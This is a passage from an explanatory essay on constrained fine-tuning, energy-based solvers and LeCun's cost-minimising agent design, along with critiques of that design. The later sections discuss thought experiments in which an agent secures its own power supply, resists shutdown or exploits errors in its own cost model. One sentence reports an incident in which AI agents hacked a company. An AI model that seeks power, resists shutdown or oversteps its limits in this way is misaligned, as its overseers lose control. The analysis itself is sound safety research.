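where μ is the multiplier. It adjusts the model to raise L and adjusts μ to lower L, without letting μ fall below zero. While μ stays fixed, μθ is a constant and the rest is a reward with a KL penalty. The best model is then the tilted distribution with a temperature β of 1/μ. So at any given moment the constraint is a weighted reward, and the program differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in how it sets the weight:

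μ ← max{ 0, μ + η (θ − average reward) }

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the average reward is below θ and falls while it is above. The designers choose a level of reward, and training finds the temperature that produces it.

In the three-answer example, the original model's average proxy score is 3.6. Requiring an average of 5 gives a temperature of about 1.24, at which the model gives the exploit 11% of the time and the average true value is 3.9. Requiring a score of 5 from every answer reduces the exploit's frequency to 0.3%. The average constraint does much worse because a few very high scores can make up for many mediocre ones. Requiring an average of 9 would force the model to give the exploit at least 80% of the time, since no other answer scores above 5.

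The adaptive weight does limit how often the model uses an exploit with a very high score. Suppose the exploit scored 20 instead of 10. At a fixed temperature of 1.24, the model would give it 99.7% of the time. With the constraint, the average score reaches 5 at a higher temperature, about 3.75, where the model gives the exploit 7% of the time. But the average true value is then 3.57, slightly below the original model's 3.60. The model meets the requirement without improving, because the exploit supplies most of the extra score.

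Many language-model training programs already contain a multiplier of this kind. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) explains that developers often set a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust the penalty's coefficient, β. The program raises β in proportion to the percentage excess when the divergence is above the target, and lowers β when the divergence is below it. The KL penalty then enforces a constraint, even though the formula looks like a reward with a fixed penalty.

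### Holding several scores at their useful levels

Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to address over-optimisation. Developers often add up several scores, each for a different aspect of quality, and each score may stop tracking quality at a different level, which Moskovitz and colleagues call its proxy point. Their method finds each score's proxy point, then trains the model to reach those levels and stay there.

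They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. The model read a few lines of a conversation and wrote the next one. One proxy was METEOR, which measures how closely the model's words match the line a person actually wrote. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put the model's line in the same category (such as a question or a piece of information) as the real one, and 0 otherwise.

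To find the proxy points, they trained the model on the METEOR score and the intent score one at a time, with no KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score, which rose and then fell in both cases. They then fitted a surface to the results from all the runs and took its highest point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These levels differed from those found from each score alone, because the two scores are correlated, and they worked better as thresholds.

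They compared ordinary training with four alternatives. All of them use PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Method | What it aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The highest weighted sum of the scores, with a KL limit | Worse than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Both scores at their proxy points, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best methods |
| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum, with neither score above its proxy point | Unstable, and worse than the two best methods |
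| μ-PPO | The smallest KL divergence, with both scores at or above their proxy points | Second best |
| ξ-PPO | The smallest KL divergence, with both scores exactly at their proxy points | Best by a small margin |

The last two methods differ because of their multipliers. In μ-PPO, a multiplier can't fall below zero, so the program can stop rewarding a score but can't push it back down. The intent score drifted past its proxy point, perhaps because the model was still learning to raise METEOR. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative, which penalises a score that is too high.

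PPO-SAT is the most direct version of satisfying requirements instead of maximising, because it penalises any deviation from the two target levels. Its poor result suggests that stating the goal as a target is not enough. Moskovitz and colleagues credit the learned weights for the success of μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. But both methods also make closeness to the original model their main objective, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of that objective from the benefit of learned weights.

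The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% lower made the evaluation score level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher also made the score worse. The algorithm's weights help to explain why higher thresholds did harm. With two scores, the weight on staying close to the original model is 2 minus the sum of the weights on the scores, each at most 1. If the model can't reach a threshold, the weight on that score keeps rising. Once both weights are near 1, almost nothing holds the model near the original, and the program again maximises the proxies.

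When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO. This is probably the most useful result in practice, because a fixed weighting that works well for one length of training can lead to over-optimisation in a longer run.

The evaluation score is a serious weakness in the evidence. It averaged three measures of word overlap with the real reply and three measures of variety, with no human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these measures so that over-optimising the two proxies would lower the score. They also used the score both to find the thresholds and to judge the methods. The comparison is reasonably fair, because PPO got an equal number of trial runs to tune its weights, but it shows only that constraints can hold a model at a known good point. Developers still need some access to the true objective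 to find that point. One variant saved computation by searching for the thresholds during a single training run, but it still had to query the evaluation score repeatedly.

### Later work on constrained fine-tuning

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the procedure with a reward model built from a language model, which is closer to current practice. It found that tanh, the smooth function used to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, slowed their response, so they stayed high for too long after the model had met the constraint. Cutting the values off at −1 and 1 instead avoided this delay. The delay matters for gaming because the program keeps rewarding a score after it should have stopped.

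Several other papers use constraints to balance helpfulness against safety. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the model's estimated harm started above the limit, so the multiplier rose, then fell once the harm dropped below the limit. Loosening the limit produced a model that scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

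*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles by maximising a safety score with a minimum level of helpfulness. It also explains that slightly raising the multiplier, which is the weight on helpfulness, raises the average helpfulness score in proportion to how much that score varies among the model's answers to the same prompt. Changing the weight therefore has no effect if all the answers are equally helpful. If they vary, the weight has only one best value, which a program can find by following the gap between the average score and the minimum.

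In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, the original model's average helpfulness score was −0.887, and the required minimum was −0.647. After training, the average on the training prompts was −0.648, which was 0.0006 below the minimum. A result this close to the minimum is expected, because the objective does not reward helpfulness beyond it. The safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On new prompts, the model met the helpfulness minimum. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the small shortfall shows that the optimisation worked, but not that users would find the answers helpful enough.

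Training may also fail to settle because the model and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other. In the simplest case, L = μx, the model changes x to raise L while the program changes μ to lower it, and with very small steps the pair circles the solution without reaching it. Moskovitz and colleagues note that their type of training is guaranteed to converge only for the average of all the versions produced during training, and only under idealised assumptions. But developers release a single version, usually the last. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to make the last version converge. Its combined objective is a single weighted reward, with preset weights for the soft goals and multipliers for the hard requirements.

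### Constraints on text as the model writes it

Developers can also impose constraints on a finished language model at run time. COLD decoding, which Qin, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds up several soft constraints on a whole text to form an energy. One term may be low for fluent text, another for text that contains certain keywords, and another for text that leads naturally to a given ending. The method represents a text as a table of scores, one for each possible token at each position, so that the energy has a gradient. It then repeatedly applies

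y ← y − η ∇E(y) + noise

where y is the table and η is the step size. This is a form of MCMC that follows the gradient, known as Langevin dynamics. At the end, the program turns the table into words by choosing, at each position, from the tokens that the language model considers most likely.

The constraints are finite penalties, so a text can omit a keyword if that makes it fluent enough to offset the penalty. A table with low energy may not correspond to any sensible sentence, so the last step restricts the choice to likely tokens, which brings the result back towards the language model's usual output.

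For hard constraints, the most common approach is to block any token that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. This guarantees valid output but can badly distort how often the model gives each valid answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while every continuation after B is. Without blocking, only 8% of the model's valid answers would start with A. With blocking, 90% do, because A doesn't break any rule yet, and those answers then have to continue in a way the model would almost never choose.

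Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) as a better way to impose such rules. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it for code and other formal languages. Their target is

g(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Z

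where p is the original language model and Φ multiplies together the results of all the checks. A check gives 0 or 1 for a hard rule, and any non-negative number for a preference. This is the tilted distribution again, with Φ(x) in place of exp(r(x)/β).

The program develops several partial texts in parallel and resamples them according to their weights, as DAS does with images. At each step it extends each text with a token that the grammar permits. It then multiplies the text's weight by the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens, and by the result of any slower checks.

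In the example with A and B, each text that starts with A gets a weight of 0.01 and each text that starts with B keeps a weight of 1. Nine texts that start with A and one that starts with B have total weights of 0.09 and 1, so A has the correct share of about 8%. The slower checks might run an unfinished program to see whether it crashes, which would take far too long to do for every token in the vocabulary.

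Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten texts in parallel. Three tasks used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the data-science task used one with 70 billion. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored by estimated drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data-science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
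| Blocking ungrammatical tokens | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| All checks, but no resampling | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All checks, with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Grammar alone helped only a little. The slower checks brought most of the improvement in three tasks, and resampling added much more in the same three. The corrected weights also made the results more faithful to the target. Loula and colleagues found that the methods that came closest to g generally did best, and the texts with the highest weights tended to be the most accurate.

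These experiments separate meeting the constraints from doing the task, because an answer can pass the checks and still be wrong. In the planning task, the model translated a description of a goal into a formal language. The slower check simulated a correct plan and tested whether the final state satisfied the model's version of the goal. If the description asks for a certain tower of blocks, a goal containing only "the robot's arm is empty" can still pass this check. Similarly, a database query can use valid column names but answer a different question. Even the full method got fewer than half of the planning goals right.

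The constraints were useful because the original model already gave reasonable goals more probability than trivial ones, and the checks removed many of its mistakes. Picking at random among all the texts that pass the checks would mostly return irrelevant ones. The results therefore support adding constraints to a good reference distribution, but they don't test the effect of training a model to pass the checks.

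### Puzzles with a complete specification

In some problems, an answer that passes every check is correct. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. There are 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and the energy can be the number of these pairs that contain the same digit. With the given digits held fixed, a completed grid has an energy of zero if and only if it solves the puzzle.

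A solver can still fail with this energy by getting stuck at a grid where any one change raises the energy, but anyone can tell from the nonzero energy that the grid is wrong. The solver can't game the energy, because every grid with zero energy is a solution.

A neural network can also learn the energy function. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) trained a network to assign low energies to correct solutions without giving it the rules. Their method, IRED, learns a sequence of ten energy landscapes, from very smooth to very sharp. As with a diffusion model, training on noisy solutions makes the energy's gradient point back towards the correct ones. IRED also generates corrupted solutions and trains the network to assign them higher energies than the correct one. To solve a new puzzle, it starts from random numbers and follows the gradient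 downhill through each landscape in turn, keeping a step only if the energy falls.

IRED was trained on fairly easy Sudoku puzzles, with 31 to 42 digits given. It solved 99.4% of new puzzles of the same kind and 62.1% of harder ones, with 17 to 34 digits given. The best earlier method in the comparison solved 28.6% of the harder puzzles. Taking more steps at run time considerably improved IRED's results on hard puzzles.

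Du and colleagues found that other failures occurred because the network gave an invalid grid a lower energy than the true solution. In those cases, a better search would be more likely to find the invalid grid. This is the same problem as a reward model that overrates an exploit, and it occurred even though the true rules are short and exact. Training on corrupted solutions, which is meant to prevent such errors, raised accuracy on the harder puzzles only from 59.7% to 62.1%.

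Newer solvers do much better. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 1.8 million parameters that reaches 99.4% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, in a single attempt. If it makes five attempts and keeps the one with the lowest energy, accuracy rises to 99.9%. Choosing the lowest-energy candidate is safe here because the learned energy agrees closely with the rules. The method also found many different answers to puzzles that have more than one. Given a 10-by-10 chessboard with some queens already placed, 20 attempts found 92% of the ways to add the rest so that no queen attacks another.

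*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) uses a type of energy from the 1980s that adds up a penalty for each pair of cells. Its solver, CRAM, learned the penalties from solved puzzles in 42 milliseconds and then solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme. CRAM fills the empty cells at random, changes one cell at a time with some randomness to escape dead ends, and stops when the energy is about as low as that of the training solutions. The penalties can also be set by hand, using the same fixed value for every conflict. That version needs no training and solved every test puzzle.

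CRAM's energy probably learns so well because all of Sudoku's rules concern pairs of cells. A network that can represent more complicated rules also has more ways to be wrong. Hoover and colleagues say their energy would struggle with more complex reasoning, and warn that high scores on such puzzles don't predict success on harder problems.

### Kona

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has made the broadest claims for this approach. It launched an energy-based system called Kona 1.0 in January 2026 and planned trials with partners in manufacturing, energy and semiconductors, according to *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning* (Payne, 2026). It also appointed Yann LeCun, who was lead author on the 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, to chair its research board.

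Logical Intelligence's main public evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in an average of 313 milliseconds, while a group of language models solved 2%. The best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company says that Kona proposes a complete grid, computes an energy from all the constraints at once and revises the parts that violate them. It also says that Kona learned the structure of the constraints without training on solved puzzles. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* says that a model can also compute an energy for an unfinished chain of reasoning, which would help to locate the step that introduced a contradiction.

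No independent test of Kona appears to be public as of December 2026, so the company is the only source for these figures. The comparison is also weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the company didn't let them run code. It argues that they would have written a brute-force search, which would test coding and not reasoning. That is a fair choice for an experiment about reasoning, but a business with a fully specified problem would let the model write the program. Hoover and colleagues solved every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme with a single hand-set cost, so a score of 96.2% on hard puzzles isn't strong evidence of a new ability, although the two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty.

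The company's claims about what Kona could do go well beyond puzzles. Its demonstration page, *KONA 1.0 EBM*, calls Kona a first glimpse of a "self-aligning system". The product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises "Certainty, Not Probability" and describes a layer that determines which actions are valid, safe and permissible. In a September 2026 interview that TWiT.tv summarised in *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an executive stressed that such models give deterministic outcomes. But a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer each time it receives the same input. Certainty that an action meets a list of constraints is valuable if the list is right. A Sudoku test can't show whether Kona, or the people who configure it, would choose the right constraints for a power grid.

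### When nobody can write down the whole goal

A hospital ward manager might use a program to draw up the monthly rota, specifying that every shift needs three nurses, that nobody may work more than five days in a row, and that everyone gets at least eleven hours between shifts. The program can check these constraints exactly. It might still produce a rota that satisfies them all, and so has zero energy, but in which one nurse works every weekend and two who dislike each other intensely share every night shift. The manager would reject this rota immediately but hadn't thought to forbid it.

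Adding a rule about weekends would fix one problem. How many more rules are needed depends on how many of the rotas that pass are still unacceptable. If 999 out of every 1,000 valid rotas have some flaw that the manager hasn't mentioned, a solver that picks one at random will almost always pick a flawed one. A human planner avoids most of these flaws by starting from last month's rota and changing only what has to change. Last month's rota serves as a reference because it reflects many things the staff will accept that nobody has written down.

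Sudoku needs no such reference. CRAM can start from random digits because it doesn't matter how strange the path is or how unusual the final grid looks. More computation can only make a correct answer more likely when the energy is exact. But if the list of requirements is incomplete, a more powerful search can find unusual outputs that meet every listed requirement and that the designers are less likely to have considered when they wrote the list.

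Errors are also much harder to detect when the goal is incomplete. Du and colleagues could tell that their network scored some invalid grids better than valid ones because a few lines of code can check any grid against the real rules. No program can fully check a rota, a summary or a piece of advice, so the manager or reader has to notice what is wrong. If they notice, they can often turn the complaint into another constraint. Constraints are therefore a good way to record known failures, but satisfying all of them doesn't show how many other failures remain.

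## Agents that plan by minimising a cost

Yann LeCun, lead author of the 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, has proposed AI agents that plan by minimising a cost. Before acting, such an agent would predict the results of many possible plans, score each prediction and choose the plan with the lowest cost. LeCun argues that people could control these agents because people would design the cost. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta for his own startup, AMI Labs, to build the predictive models that such agents need.

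A Sudoku solver can compute the energy of a completed grid exactly, but an agent can't observe the future, so it scores a prediction instead. A bad plan can get a low cost either because the cost function leaves out something important or because the prediction is wrong.

### How the agent chooses its actions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes the design. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s[0], from cameras and other sensors. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, which is a network trained to predict the results of actions, then predicts the state after each one:

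s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

A cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), which LeCun calls an energy and compares to discomfort. The plan's total cost is the sum of these numbers, and the actor changes the actions to lower it. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can follow the gradient of the cost back through the world model to the actions, though LeCun also allows search methods that need no gradient. Once the actor has found a low-cost plan, the agent carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again.

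Control engineers have used this procedure, known as model predictive control, for decades. LeCun's agent, by contrast, would learn the world model and part of the cost. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he says the model should predict an abstract description of the world, not every pixel of a video. Similarly, the ideal gas law predicts pressure without tracking each molecule.

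Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent can also train a faster network to imitate the planner's choices and then act without planning. LeCun notes that this reactive mode uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose an action. Safety terms in the cost would then affect behaviour only through the examples the fast network learned from. He criticises language models for much the same dependence on training.

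### Fixed costs, learned costs and guardrails

The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designers build in and training can't change. LeCun says it must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In his examples, a low battery, excessive force or extreme heat would raise a robot's cost, while standing up or seeing joy in nearby people would lower it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also mentions damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules.

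The TCⱼ terms make up the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs beyond the few steps that the agent can afford to simulate. A memory stores each state together with its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training takes a past state s(τ) and adjusts the critic to reduce

( IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ)) )²

where δ is a delay. A robot might learn in this way that being far from a charger often leads to a flat battery. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes changes in the critic as a model of the influence of culture, norms and other people. Under this training rule, however, the critic can learn a norm only if keeping or breaking it later affects the intrinsic cost.

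A module called the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task. Making the safety terms immutable therefore doesn't guarantee that they affect behaviour, because the configurator can set their weights to zero. The designers would have to fix those weights as well.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) separates the task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, from guardrail objectives, which are meant to ensure safety. The guardrail objectives apply to the entire predicted trajectory. If they applied only to the final state, a robot could knock someone over on its way to the kitchen without penalty. Long tasks would use several levels of planning. To get from New York to Paris, a high-level planner might choose to go to the airport, and a lower-level one would then find a taxi, with guardrails at both levels.

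The slides describe the agent both as minimising the guardrail costs and as having to satisfy the guardrails, and the two can lead to different behaviour. If the agent adds the costs together, violating a guardrail adds only a finite penalty, and a delivery robot might push through a crowd to avoid a long enough detour.

### LeCun's case for safety by design

LeCun's argument begins with what he regards as a basic flaw in language models. They write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

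(1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. LeCun concludes in his slides that nobody can make such models factual or controllable without a major redesign. In the *Dædalus* interview, he adds that fine-tuning covers common questions but always leaves a long tail of prompts that training missed.

The formula is a poor guide to how language models behave, because it assumes that errors are independent and that a model never corrects one. LeCun has also become less absolute about fine-tuning. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid giving dangerous answers, according to Park (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

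A planning agent would consider the consequences of a whole plan before taking the first step, and would choose every plan by minimising the guardrail costs along with the task cost. This is what LeCun means by systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The agent would not need retraining for each new situation, because the same cost would apply to whatever the world model predicted.

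He also argues in the 2022 paper that writing an objective is simpler and more robust than programming a behaviour. A robot that minimises a cost for a low battery can look for another socket when the usual one is broken, whereas a fixed routine would fail. But the same flexibility lets the planner lower the cost in ways the designers never considered.

Another attraction is that people might be able to inspect the agent's reasons. The online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that the agent chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a low-cost state. A separate program could check the predicted states for disasters before the agent acts. The essay also reports LeCun's suggestion that the configurator might only set the weights on a few fixed drives, which would make the agent easier to control and predict. Some commenters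 on the essay were less optimistic about inspection because the predicted states are lists of numbers inside a network, and someone would first have to work out what they mean.

LeCun sees the remaining difficulties as ordinary engineering. In his slides, he proposes solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes (isolated computer systems). He writes that humanity already knows how to design objectives for people and organisations through "law making". Park reports that LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually, so that no system would suddenly become powerful enough to dominate humanity. In the *Dædalus* interview, he predicts that people will remain in charge of AI systems that are better than them at research, and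 will still decide what those systems work on.

LeCun applies the same reasoning to recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he says in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and calls the incidents "totally preventable".

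Better sandboxes might well have prevented these incidents. But if an agent follows its instructions and breaks into another company's systems along the way, the instructions left out something important. LeCun's diagnosis therefore supports his critics' view that objectives are hard to write. It also suggests that testing in sandboxes, at least as companies now build them, is less dependable than his plan requires.

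### Byrnes's reply

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, but not his confidence in the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) asks exactly what code would go into it. He argues that nobody has written a cost that gives strong reason to expect a capable agent to be controllable or to care about people. LeCun's 2022 paper contains only a few phrases about empathy, praise and human company.

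Some of the drives LeCun names could work against human control. If a robot's cost rises when its battery is low, and its world model predicts that people may not recharge it, then a plan that secures its own power supply has a lower expected cost. Pain and curiosity lead to similar results. Removing these three drives would not solve the problem, because many other goals, such as Byrnes's example of designing a better solar cell, also make it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

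The drives meant to produce kindness have a different problem. Byrnes tries to fill in the missing details with the most obvious approach, in which people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or are in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that an agent could get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they praised it constantly. It might also find that a video of certain strange textures scores even better, although it shows nothing anybody would value.

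Freezing the network doesn't help with this, because its mistakes would be frozen too. The agent also relies on the critic to estimate the long-term costs of plans unlike anything in its memory. If the critic underestimates the cost of one bizarre plan among millions, the planner, which searches for low costs, is likely to select that plan. In Byrnes's terms, the agent itself is the adversary that finds inputs on which its networks fail.

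Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess how the intrinsic cost would work, and his scenarios are thought experiments that can't show how often such failures would happen. LeCun's guardrails could include a rule against restraining people, but the rule would need its own detector. If that detector is a trained network, the planner could exploit its errors as well. Byrnes accepts that kind motives are possible in principle, because most humans have them, but says nobody understands the mechanism well enough to program it.

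As of December 2026, LeCun does not appear to have replied directly in public. One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* had read part of a 2019 online debate between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The commenter thought LeCun was relying on safeguards that let people recover when a system behaves badly, rather than on specifying the right values from the start.

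Much of the disagreement is about whether testing can reveal a bad cost function in time. LeCun expects engineers to find mistakes in a sandbox and correct them, as they do with aircraft. Byrnes expects each correction to leave other errors on unfamiliar inputs, and a capable agent in the real world will meet many situations that no sandbox contained. Unlike an aeroplane, the agent also searches for low-cost plans, and that search can find and exploit flaws in the cost function.

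### Whether a lower bound on the cost makes minimising safer

LeCun has also argued on social media that engineers design machines to minimise costs, not to maximise a utility that can grow without limit. A cost can't fall below zero, so in his view minimising it can't send a system out of control.

The argument is correct about one kind of failure, in which a planner chooses a plan because of a rare, enormous error in the score. Suppose one plan guarantees a reward of 5, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of an apparent reward of 10 million and otherwise gives nothing. The second plan has an average reward of 10, so a planner that maximises the average will choose it. If the agent instead minimises a cost that runs from 2 for achieving nothing to 0 for complete success, a one-in-a-million chance can lower the average cost by at most two millionths. The bound limits the damage such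 an error can do, so it would also prevent the heavy-tailed failures described for language models.

The protection comes from the bound, however, and not from minimising. Designers can bound a reward too, and a bounded cost can still have its lowest value in the wrong place. For instance, the formula

C = 1 / (1 + exp(r))

turns any reward r into a cost between 0 and 1 without changing which outcome is best. In the three-answer example, the good, mediocre and exploitative answers would have costs of about 0.007, 0.047 and 0.00005. A planner that minimises this cost still picks the exploit. The measured cost can be close to zero while the harm that the designers care about is enormous.

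A lower bound also doesn't make the agent stop at a reasonable point. Suppose a robot's cost is 1 on each day that its battery runs flat and 0 otherwise. If people forget to charge it on 1% of days, its expected cost is 3.65 a year. Taking control of the charger might reduce the risk to 0.1% and the expected cost to 0.365, and guarding the charger might reduce it further. Each step lowers the cost by less than the one before, but a planner that minimises cost will still take it unless another term adds more cost than the step removes. A planner that instead stopped once its expected cost was below 5 a year would have no reason to take control of the charger, but it would be meeting a threshold rather than minimising cost.

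Critics of LeCun's argument have made similar points. They also note that minimisation works well when a cost function has a single minimum, but the cost function for acting in the real world may have many.

LeCun's paper describes pleasure as "low or negative intrinsic energy", so it does not set the lower bound at zero. That makes little difference by itself, since adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the choice between plans of the same length. But the paper doesn't state any other lower bound.

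*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes the costs as mathematically equivalent to rewards in reinforcement learning. In the comments, its author suggested that the agent might not be a utility maximiser, because the configurator can change the cost over time. Another commenter replied that the agent would still minimise some expected cost at any given moment, which could be enough to make it seek power. A changing cost would also be harder to inspect than a fixed one.

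### Planning as an attack on the agent's own model

Even with a perfect cost, an agent can choose a dangerous plan if its world model's predictions are wrong. Suppose that 90% of the delivery robot's candidate plans would hit someone in the crowd, and that the world model correctly predicts the collision for 99.9% of these but predicts a clear path for the rest. The plans it gets wrong appear both short and safe, so they have the lowest cost. As with exploits in best-of-n, a search through 9,000 candidates will almost always choose one of them.

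Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, showed this effect in a simulated chemical reactor. A controller had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour by adjusting three valves while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals. The researchers trained a network on about half a million steps of simulated operation, then used its gradient to optimise a 30-hour plan for an objective that included a pressure target of 2,850 kilopascals. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the outcome was far from the network's prediction and the pressure went over the limit.

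Their remedy was to penalise unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove random noise from records of past operation. For a short stretch of a plan, x, the penalty is

α ‖g(x) − x‖²

where g(x) is the network's output and α is a weight. Familiar sequences change little when they pass through the network, while strange ones tend to change more. With the penalty, the plan reached the production target in about ten hours, much faster than the reactor's conventional controllers.

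This penalty acts as a reference distribution. It approximates the objective

predicted reward + α log p(plan)

where p is the probability of seeing such a plan in past experience. With its sign reversed, this is the combined energy E′ from the discussion of tilted distributions, with α in place of β. The planner still searches for the single best plan and doesn't sample, but the objective now includes a cost for departing from familiar behaviour.

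Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, replaced the denoiser with a network that outputs an explicit energy. This energy is low for familiar combinations of state, action and next state, while an ordinary reward still specifies the task. Using world models trained for 300 episodes, both groups tested their penalties on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that earns reward for moving forward quickly.

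| Search method | No penalty | Denoiser penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 | 13,052 |
| Gradient descent (Adam) | Failed | 12,796 | Not tested |

The cross-entropy method (CEM), which uses no gradients, draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. In the table's clearest result, the gradient method failed completely without a penalty because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. The other differences are less certain because the standard deviations were about 3,000. The explicit energy, for example, was only 85 points better than the denoiser.

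Neither penalty helped these pre-trained planners on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The world model soon became accurate on those tasks, leaving few errors for the planner to exploit. Favouring familiar situations also limits learning, because an agent can't learn from situations it avoids. When Boney and colleagues trained agents from scratch, those with the denoiser learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten.

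The penalty network also has errors, which a planner might exploit. Boney and colleagues acknowledge this problem for neural networks in general, but argue that a denoiser avoids it because it learns the gradient of the log-probability directly. That seems too optimistic, since a learned gradient can also be wrong where the network had no training data. The penalty helped with the planners they tested, but they didn't test a planner designed to defeat it.

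### Gradient planning in recent world models

Newer experiments use world models closer to the ones LeCun recommends, which predict abstract features of images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) used DINO-WM, in which a frozen network turns each camera image into a list of features and a second network predicts how actions will change them. The cost is the squared distance between the predicted final features and the features of a goal image.

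Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation by carrying out each plan in a simulator and calculating

gap = actual cost − predicted cost

On a maze task with 50 test cases, the gradient planner steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the actual cost, so the gap between them grew. CEM had almost no gap. Two possible explanations are that gradient descent leads the model into states it never saw in training, and that training a model to predict the next state doesn't make its gradients reliable, much as accurate image classifiers can have erratic gradients.

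They tried a remedy for each problem. The first was to run the planner's own plans in the simulator, add the true outcomes to the training data and retrain the model. This did not improve gradient planning. The second was adversarial training, which trains the model to predict correctly despite small changes to the states and actions, chosen to increase its prediction error as much as possible. With this model, gradient planning matched or beat CEM on six simulated tasks and on a dataset of real human movements, in a tenth of the time. Both remedies added training data, so the difference suggests that smoother gradients mattered more than extra data about the planner's mistakes.

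Another approach changes the planner. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs but keeps the gradient through the actions. This stops the search from following erratic gradients to imagined states that the model handles badly, though the search can still choose actions whose effects the model mispredicts.

### When more planning makes plans worse

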